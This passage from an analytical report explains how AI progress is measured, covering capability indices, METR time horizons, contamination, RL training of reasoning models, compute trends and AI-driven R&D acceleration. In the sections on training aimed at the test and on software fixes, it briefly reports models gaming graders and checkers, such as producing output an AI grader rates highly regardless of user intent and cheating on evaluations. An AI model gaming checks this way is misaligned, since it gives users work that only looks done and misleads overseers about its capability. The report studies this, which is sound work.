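| Q | 73% | 12% | 1 |
| R | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| S | – | 73% | 4 |

On the easy test, P, Q and R scored σ(0) = 50%, σ(1) = 73% and σ(2) = 88%, so their capabilities are 0, 1 and 2. Q and R's scores on the hard test require α(1 − D) = −2 and α(2 − D) = −1, which gives that test a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 3. S scored 73% on the hard test, so its capability is one unit above that difficulty, at 4, which is four units ahead of P. The formula predicts that P would have scored about 5% on the hard test.

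The link is only as accurate as the scores of the models in the middle. If R had scored 35% on the hard test instead of 27%, the estimate for S would fall from 4 to about 3.2. Real estimates use many such links, but the newest benchmarks have few. The researchers think their method overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks because most models score close to zero on them.

### What a unit of capability means

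The capability of the best models rose by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5, at 2.09, and GPT-5, at 2.65. GPT-4 is at 1.60. The public index uses larger numbers for the same scale. The study also uses these values to estimate software progress and to date a change in the trend, which it places in 2024.

Only the differences between C and D affect the predicted scores, so the researchers had to choose a zero and a size for the unit. They did this by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common sense, to 0 and its slope to 1. On a benchmark with that slope, gaining one unit of capability multiplies the odds of a right answer by e, or about 2.7. A year's progress of 0.55 units would raise a score from 50% to 63% on that benchmark, and from 50% to 84% on one with a slope of 3.

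The ratio between two models' index values doesn't measure how many times better one is than the other. GPT-5's value is about 1.7 times GPT-4's, but setting a different benchmark at zero would change that ratio while leaving every predicted score the same. There is also no reason to expect each unit to be equally useful. A small gain in reliability may make a model dependable enough for a company to use, while a larger gain elsewhere may change nothing for its users. The index ignores price and speed.

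Even the claim that capability rises by equal steps depends on the S-shaped curve and on which benchmarks are included. For example, splitting one benchmark into two halves would make its questions count double. The steady upward line is still informative, because the method did not force the estimates to line up with release dates.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a unit that is easier to picture. It measures the difficulty of a task by how long a person takes to do it, and asks how long a task can be before a model fails half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

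1. Collect self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can mark as passed or failed.
2. Pay skilled professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can, and take the geometric mean of the successful times. For tasks without reliable times, experts estimate them.
3. Have the model attempt each task several times.
4. Fit a curve that relates the model's success rate to the human time.

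The curve is

**p = σ(β(ln h − ln t))**

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

With h = 12 hours and β = 0.6, close to the values for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, the curve gives a 98% chance of success on a one-minute task and 40% on a 24-hour task. The 80% horizon is only about 71 minutes, so a model with a 12-hour horizon still fails one time in five on tasks that take a person little more than an hour. Models are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a 12-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the model works for 12 hours.

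A 50% success rate can hide large differences between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a time horizon of around two and a quarter hours when METR first measured it. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's original study, published in March 2025, found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, when GPT-2's was about two seconds. In January, METR (2026) released a set of 228 tasks, up from 170. The first five rows below come from that release, and the last is METR's estimate from February.

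| Model | 50% time horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.5 hours | 6–98 hours |

With the new tasks, the doubling time over the whole period stayed at seven months. For models released since 2023, changing the tasks alone shortened the estimated doubling time by a fifth, from 165 days to 131 (interval 107 to 161).

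The intervals widen towards the bottom of the table because the test had too few long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. The interval for Opus 4.6 spans a factor of about 16. At one doubling every 131 days, that is more than a year of progress, so the test could hardly distinguish this model from its successors. In a February progress report, METR (2026) called the expanded set nearly saturated. In May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

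*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), METR's next update, added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing the news site The Information, that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The human times for the added tasks are again estimates, so the one-week figure is much less certain than the one-hour horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

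### How exact the horizons are

Choices in the analysis can change a model's horizon even when its results stay the same. In March METR (2026) reported that it had corrected a mistake in the curve fitting, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and brought Opus 4.6's down to 12 hours. METR then tried counting every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success. This made the model's record strictly better, yet its horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. Occasional failures on very easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, which raises the success rate it predicts for long tasks. Without those failures, the curve is steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

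The human times are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts by its contractors are within about a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of 4. The longest recorded times are probably overestimates, since the highest values in noisy data usually are. Correcting for this might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out any reduction from 0 to 60%. It considers the choice of tasks a larger source of error than any of these.

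The growth rate is more robust than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in human times through the calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every human time is double what it should be, every horizon is too, and the doubling time stays the same. However, an error that grows with task length would change the doubling time. This could happen if METR's better contractors took the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler had no data to test.

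Some doublings of the time horizon may also be harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly more difficult for the models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. The best models crossed that easier range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so some of the rapid growth in those years probably reflects the small differences in difficulty between these tasks rather than improvement in the models.

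### Test questions in the training data

Both measures can overstate progress if the test questions were in the models' training data. The effect can be large on public benchmarks. Baidu's ERNIE model fell from first place to last when researchers counted answers to leaked questions as wrong. Leaks in any benchmark the index includes also affect the index.

METR keeps about 85% of its tasks private, so it can check how much the public ones affect its results. When it dropped the public tasks, most models' time horizons changed by only 5% to 10%, sometimes upwards. The exception was Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell by 40%, from 12 hours to a little over seven. Almost all of that drop came from five public tasks that involve improving machine-learning programs. Opus 4.6 always succeeded at one of these, which Opus 4.5 had never done.

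Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. METR thinks the scores are genuine because Opus 4.6 also does unusually well on other tasks of this kind. That is plausible, but it depends partly on Anthropic's own statement. Whether or not the scores are genuine, a few of the 228 tasks accounted for almost five hours of the horizon.

### Training aimed at the test

Even if no test questions have leaked, a developer can raise a model's score by training it on similar problems. This is hard to avoid with reinforcement learning, which works best on tasks whose results a program can check, because those tasks are also the easiest to turn into benchmarks. Models can also learn to satisfy the checker instead of doing the work. Thezvi finds GPT-6.2 Astra very good at producing output that an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted.

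METR chooses a model's tools and instructions using a separate set of tasks, and its staff review suspicious runs for cheating before publishing a result. In the index, training for one benchmark changes a model's capability estimate only a little if its other scores stay the same. This protects less against a developer who trains for a whole category of tests, and the index's benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning.

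Solutions to open problems are the best evidence that the gains don't come only from preparing models for particular tests. No model could have been trained on a proof of the Riemann hypothesis before one existed. But a list of solved conjectures has no scale, so it can confirm that models have improved without showing how fast.

### One number for many skills

Models differ in their particular strengths as well as in overall ability. Anthropic's Claude models did better than the index predicted on the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified but worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. An earlier Epoch AI analysis of nearly the same data found that two numbers per model explained most of the variation in scores. The first was close to the index, and the second was high for models that were strong at programming but weak at vision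 and mathematics.

One number still predicts a lot. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained on average 81% of the variation between models. The index also tracks METR's results, which come from different tasks. It explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with 75% for GPQA Diamond alone. The fitted relation, with the horizon in minutes, is

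**time horizon = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)**

It gives GPT-4 a horizon of 3.8 minutes, close to METR's estimate of 3.5. One unit of capability corresponds to a 40-fold longer horizon, so a year's progress of 0.55 units corresponds to a 7.6-fold increase, or a doubling about every four months. The agreement suggests that both measures reflect something broader than performance on their own tests. But it is not fully independent confirmation, because both measures give a lot of weight to programming and mathematics, which developers have worked hard to improve.

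METR found similar exponential growth in time horizons in other fields, but the horizons differed greatly in length. It expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

### Clean tasks and messy work

METR's tasks come with complete instructions and a clear criterion for success, but most jobs involve other people, partly stated goals and results that a program cannot score. In follow-up work, METR found that models did substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when a program scored it.

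Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the benchmark with work inside AI companies. According to Naam, agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for tasks that were ambiguous or impossible. The task lengths Naam derives from index scores for the same success rate are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

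Part of this gap arises because METR times contractors who are new to the project. An employee who knows the code might do the same task up to ten times faster. The gap is also smaller at the 50% level. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, which puts the 50% horizon somewhere in that range. A 40-hour work week is 10 to 20 times as long. Familiarity with the project could explain most of that difference, but not a factor of 33 or 41.

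OpenAI's data show rapid improvement on real work. In March its agents completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks. In October they completed 35% of tasks twice as long, so the length of task they could handle at a given success rate had more than doubled in seven months. Naam argues that the 80% horizon, the length of task agents can complete 80% of the time, grew far more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October. Both can be true if agents' ability to do harder tasks is improving faster than their reliability.

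METR's November update included more direct tests of judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models had to design new evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks are closer to real research, but their results depend on the graders' opinions, and a score of zero useful designs has the same weakness as 0% on FrontierMath.

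### No common scale from 2000 to 2026

Nobody has a scale that joins the systems of 2000 to those of 2026. The digit readers and translation systems of 2000 form one group with their tests, and today's language models form another with theirs. If no system has an informative score on the other group's tests, we can add the same number to every C and D in one group without changing any predicted score, so the index formula cannot determine how far apart the groups are. A current model would score close to 100% on MNIST, which is too high to be informative, and a cheque reader cannot attempt a GPQA question.

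Measuring tasks by how long they take people doesn't make narrow and general systems comparable either. A person reads a handwritten digit in about a second, and a 1998 network could do this but nothing else. Giving that network a one-second time horizon would rate it about the same as GPT-2, which could at least attempt many different short tasks.

Records on a single task give a partial measure of progress. The telephone-speech record runs from around 2000 to 2017, when error rates came close to human performance and stopped being a useful measure. Another partial measure is the compute needed to reach a fixed result, as in the AlexNet comparison, though each such record covers only a few years.

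Perplexity could measure progress across the whole period. In *AI #197*, thezvi reports that OpenAI has published the perplexity of its models before post-training and proposed it as a way to track progress. Researchers could test an n-gram model built with the methods of 2000 and a 2026 model on the same newly written text, provided they measured loss per character, because the two models divide text into different units. The comparison would show how much better models have become at predicting language, but not what they gain in post-training or, as with any loss, which tasks they can do.

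## 2023 to 2026: reasoning models and the evidence of acceleration

OpenAI's pretrained models hardly got better at predicting text between GPT-4, in early 2023, and GPT-5.2, in late 2025. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi concludes from the company's figures that almost all of its progress in those years came from steps after pretraining. That progress was large, as the rise in FrontierMath scores shows.

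### Training a model to reason

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, often thousands of tokens long, before it answers. A transformer does a roughly fixed amount of arithmetic for each token, so writing more steps lets it use more inference compute on a hard problem. Each new token can also draw on the results already written. According to OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, GPT-4 could already use such steps well, which led the company to train later models to use them better.

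Developers use reinforcement learning for this. One common version works as follows:

1. Give the model a problem whose answer a program can check, and have it write 16 complete attempts.
2. Score each attempt 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, then subtract the average score of the 16.
3. Adjust the parameters so that the tokens in attempts with a positive result become more likely and those in attempts with a negative result become less likely.
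4. Repeat with other problems.

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt counts for +0.75 and each wrong one for −0.25. The model doesn't need to be shown a solution. Habits such as checking a result become more common because attempts that include them succeed more often. If all 16 attempts fail, each counts for 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem, so the method needs a pretrained model that succeeds at least occasionally.

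It also takes a lot of compute per problem. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token needs two FLOP per parameter to generate a token and six to learn from it, so 16 attempts of 10,000 tokens each would take about 1.3 × 10^17 FLOP, a quarter of the compute used to train AlexNet. But a million such problems would take less than 1% of GPT-4's training compute, so at first developers could expand this kind of training greatly without using much more compute in total.

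### What the new training added

Ho and Berg (2025) estimated that the move to reasoning models raised scores on some tests about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a tenfold increase takes about 17 months. The estimate includes only training compute, and reasoning models also need much more inference compute for each answer.

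Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 scaling-law study, later compared pretraining loss with the capability of finished models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives these figures for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
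|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 (reasoning) | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 (reasoning) | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had better pretraining than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher, but the reasoning model o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost no improvement in pretraining. Scores likewise rose from 130 to 140 across three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, while the loss stayed nearly the same.

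*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning. Comparing the two models can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because o3 also writes longer answers and OpenAI could have improved other parts of post-training.

### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

GPT-5, released in August 2025, used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 and 2025 so far* argues that GPT-5 probably did not have a substantially better pretrained model, and that this is some evidence that OpenAI expected to gain more from additional reinforcement learning than from additional pretraining. That expectation would have been reasonable given the figures for o3 and GPT-4.5.

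Reinforcement learning also takes less compute with a smaller model. The compute for each attempt is proportional to the number of parameters, so a model half the size can make twice as many attempts with the same compute. Serving a smaller model to customers costs less too.

Outsiders know little about the largest training runs since then. Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 24 times as much as GPT-4. *Over eight months of progress in two* guesses about 10^27 FLOP for Anthropic's Claude Mythos by extending a trend from Epoch AI. This is speculation, and there is reason to doubt such guesses. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year had taken under 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates of their compute had typically been too high.

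Epoch AI's trend of fivefold yearly growth implies that frontier training compute has increased 10,000-fold since GPT-3, so a frontier model in late 2026 would use about 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Most of the year's Claude models used less than a thirtieth of that. Anthropic and other companies may also have trained much larger models, but it now looks doubtful that every leading developer has kept up fivefold yearly growth.

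### Estimates of efficiency after 2023

Estimates of how quickly training has become more efficient differ even more for recent models than for older ones.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Range | Gain over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) | 6× | 1–50× | 216× |
| Ho's essay (February 2026) | 10× | 2–50× | 1,000× |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute, catching up (December 2025) | – | 16–60× | 4,100–216,000× |

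The ranges are so wide partly because researchers have to convert a difference in capability into a difference in compute. In the straight-line model of capability, a + b log C, they divide a new model's lead at equal compute by b and exponentiate the result. If the true value of b is half the estimate, the logarithm of the gain doubles, so an estimated gain of 6 should be 36. If b is twice the estimate, the gain should be only about 2.4. It is hard to estimate b accurately because few groups of models differ only in compute.

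The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, made a narrower estimate of how much less compute later developers needed to reach a level of capability that someone had already reached. The main objection is that the first model to reach a new level may have used its compute inefficiently. If it used four times as much as the best methods of its day required, and methods then improved sixfold in a year, an efficient model one year later would need 24 times less compute. Over two years, the same inefficiency would raise the estimated yearly improvement from sixfold to twelvefold, so the error shrinks over longer comparisons.

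Later developers can also catch up by distillation, which does much less to advance the frontier. The rate at the frontier could therefore be much lower than the catch-up rate of 16 to 60.

Errors in compute estimates could instead make the estimated yearly gain too low. If outsiders overestimated the compute of recent models fivefold but were right about models from three years earlier, the true yearly gain would be 1.7 times the estimate, or about 10 rather than 6.

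A public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun avoids some of these problems because the task and hardware stay the same. Volunteers try to train a small language model to a fixed target as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 improvements cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes. That is a 33-fold speedup in a little more than two years, or about fivefold per year. The speedup reflects fuller use of the chips as well as better algorithms, and the early gains were probably the easiest. Nobody knows how much of it would carry over to a frontier model.

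### A test on four measures

Faster efficiency gains should eventually appear as faster growth in capability. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) looked for faster growth in four measures: Epoch AI's capability index, METR's time horizon, a combined index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks.

The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a straight line, the slowest, to a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date, the fastest. They fitted each curve to the early results, checked its predictions for the next six months, added another model and repeated this. A curve that merely bends to fit every past result tends to do badly on this test.

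Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, described those three measures best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the evidence that progress sped up is stronger than the evidence for any particular rate.

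WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not trained models for these conditions. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably. The three measures that showed acceleration mostly cover mathematics and programming, so progress on other kinds of work may have accelerated less.

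The acceleration coincides only loosely with the arrival of reasoning models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in the index to April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in the time horizon to October 2024. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, an early version of o1, in September 2024. That is close to the change in the time horizon, but about five months after the index began to rise faster. Either the estimated date for the index is wrong, or something else had already begun to speed up progress.

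The speed-up could also be temporary. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* points out that compute for reinforcement learning was rapidly catching up with compute for pretraining. If reinforcement learning starts at 1% of a training budget, a developer can increase it 99-fold, to match pretraining, while only doubling the total. After that, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. The essay estimates that the whole effect might advance the long-term trend by less than a year.

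*METR Time Horizons* similarly predicted that growth in time horizons, which had reached about tenfold a year, would slow in 2026 or 2027. Growth had not clearly slowed by late 2026. The latest reported doubling time, 3.6 months, is still equivalent to about tenfold growth a year.

### OpenAI's loss suddenly falls faster

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the pretraining loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. This loss measures only pretraining, so more reinforcement learning cannot explain a fall in it. In a METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two joined straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

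The table converts some of the losses into the geometric average of the probabilities that a model gave to the right token, which equals e^(−loss). Microsoft tested its model, MAI-2, on the same text with OpenAI's permission.

| Model | Loss | Average probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% |
| MAI-2 (Microsoft), close to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.819 | 44% |
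| OpenAI model that began to produce major mathematical results | 0.76 | 47% |

The sevenfold figure depends heavily on a slow period. The loss fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which came out about a year apart, and then barely moved until GPT-5.2. The new rate is only about twice the rate between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The slow period also reflects OpenAI's choices about which models to release. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than GPT-5.2, so the company could already train a better predictor of text than the one it was selling.

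The measurement may also be distorted, because GPT-4o used a different tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If a new tokenizer divides a text into 900 tokens instead of 1,000, a model that predicts the whole text equally well will have an 11% higher loss per token. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, the chart hides some of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and exaggerates the later acceleration. But OpenAI changed the tokenizer in 2024, so this cannot have caused a bend in 2026.

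OpenAI acknowledges that the test text is small. Thezvi reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artifact of measurement, which thezvi considers possible but doubts. The fall from about 0.9 to 0.76 is seven times the 0.02 variation that Kaplan and colleagues found between otherwise identical training runs, so chance differences between runs could hardly explain it. Leaked test code could also lower a loss, but Microsoft presumably trained MAI-2 without OpenAI's code, and it still reached 0.819.

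A more basic limitation is that the text is all code, so a developer could lower this loss just by training on more code. OpenAI warns that loss on code would be a poor measure of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of their training data.

The chart also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better algorithms and how much from larger training runs. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, wanted to see the same losses plotted against training compute, but OpenAI did not publish the compute figures. OpenAI attributes the faster fall in loss mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent to automation. Without the compute figures, the losses are good evidence that pretraining improved faster in 2026, but they can't be used to calculate a rate of algorithmic progress.

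### Anthropic's progress roughly doubles

METR examined the other leading company, Anthropic, in more detail for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Its researchers spent 11 weeks with the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 staff. thezvi quotes the main results in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved on its capability index 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

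The estimate relies partly on unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three whose training ended between July and October 2026. Including unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration from 1.7, which Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model, to 1.9. thezvi notes that, with the released models alone, one could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old pace.

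METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. If training compute kept growing at its old rate, it still added to progress at the old rate, and something else caused the speedup.

METR also said the true speed-up might be smaller, because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). A March 2026 study in METR's *Notes* found that maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written software fixes that passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified. That finding concerns the level of ability, and would change the growth rate only if the rejected share changed over time.

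Outsiders can't check most of the evidence. METR wrote about 100 pages, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the removal in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much, and argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would help others go faster.

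METR's access still makes its report stronger evidence than a company's announcement. METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

### Kaplan's claim about algorithms

Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. The compute figures support this if "algorithmic" includes data and post-training. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2026 would have used 4.8 times as much compute as GPT-4 three years earlier. If software progress made training 6 times as efficient each year, it contributed a factor of 216 over the same three years. Together, these give a roughly 1,000-fold increase in effective compute, with 77% of it from software on a logarithmic scale.

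| Growth in training compute over three years | Software progress of 3× a year | 6× a year | 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8× (from GPT-4 to a model using 10^26 FLOP) | 68% | 77% | 82% |
| 125× (fivefold every year) | 41% | 53% | 59% |

For the 2026 Claude models trained with under 10^26 FLOP, software's share was even larger. The calculation compares models from two companies, and it leaves out any compute used to train larger models whose outputs the Claude models learned from. Kaplan's claim is still plausible for Anthropic, but it would be less so for a developer whose training runs had grown fivefold every year.

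But better algorithms also depend on compute, because researchers need it to test their ideas. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) built a model in which spending on compute also produces algorithmic progress. In a model like this, slower growth in compute limits the size of training runs and also reduces the number of experiments that would have made those runs more efficient.

Kaplan does not dispute the importance of experiments, and calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. METR's finding is also compatible with this, because it ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is separate from compute for experiments. As with AlexNet, how to divide the credit between algorithms and compute depends on the question being asked. Algorithms can account for most of the measured gain even if researchers needed much more compute to find them.

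### How much of the speed-up came from AI

According to Infobae, METR's estimate for Anthropic is that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026. METR stressed that this number was very uncertain, and thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025. If the rate of progress had doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, the rate without AI would have been 1.2 times the old rate. AI would then have made research about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been.

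In informal polls, Anthropic's employees gave a much higher figure, estimating that the newest internal model made them up to 12 times as productive. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because a speed-up for one person is not the same as a speed-up for the company. METR (2026) had already criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

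A large gain on some tasks can still produce a small gain overall. If AI made 45% of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the whole would go only 1.7 times as fast, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments and decide what to try. In practice, the gains are not divided so cleanly between tasks.

Other measures are also hard to convert into a rate of progress. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that Claude had led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development since August and taken some part in more than 90%. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports eight times as much code per engineer, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Thomas Kwa of METR argued in July that, under standard economic assumptions, the eightfold increase still implies that coding agents more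 than doubled what an individual researcher could do.

OpenAI reported that people remained central to its research in October. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 35% of those that involved launching them. The company also said that AI had contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent pretrained models, but it thought automation explained only a small part of the faster fall in loss.

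The results of direct tests vary widely with how much people have already improved the starting code. Tom's Hardware describes a recurring Anthropic test in which each new model tries to make training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

In the NanoGPT speedrun, METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record that volunteers had refined 78 times. GPT-5.5 gained only about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, and the apparent gains of two older models were noise. METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours, or $2,500 of labour, for a 1% gain, and spent most of that time on ideas that failed. The best agent was more cost-effective than people only for budgets below about $3,300. METR ran the test before the release of GPT-6 Astra and did not include the internal models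 behind Anthropic's latest gains.
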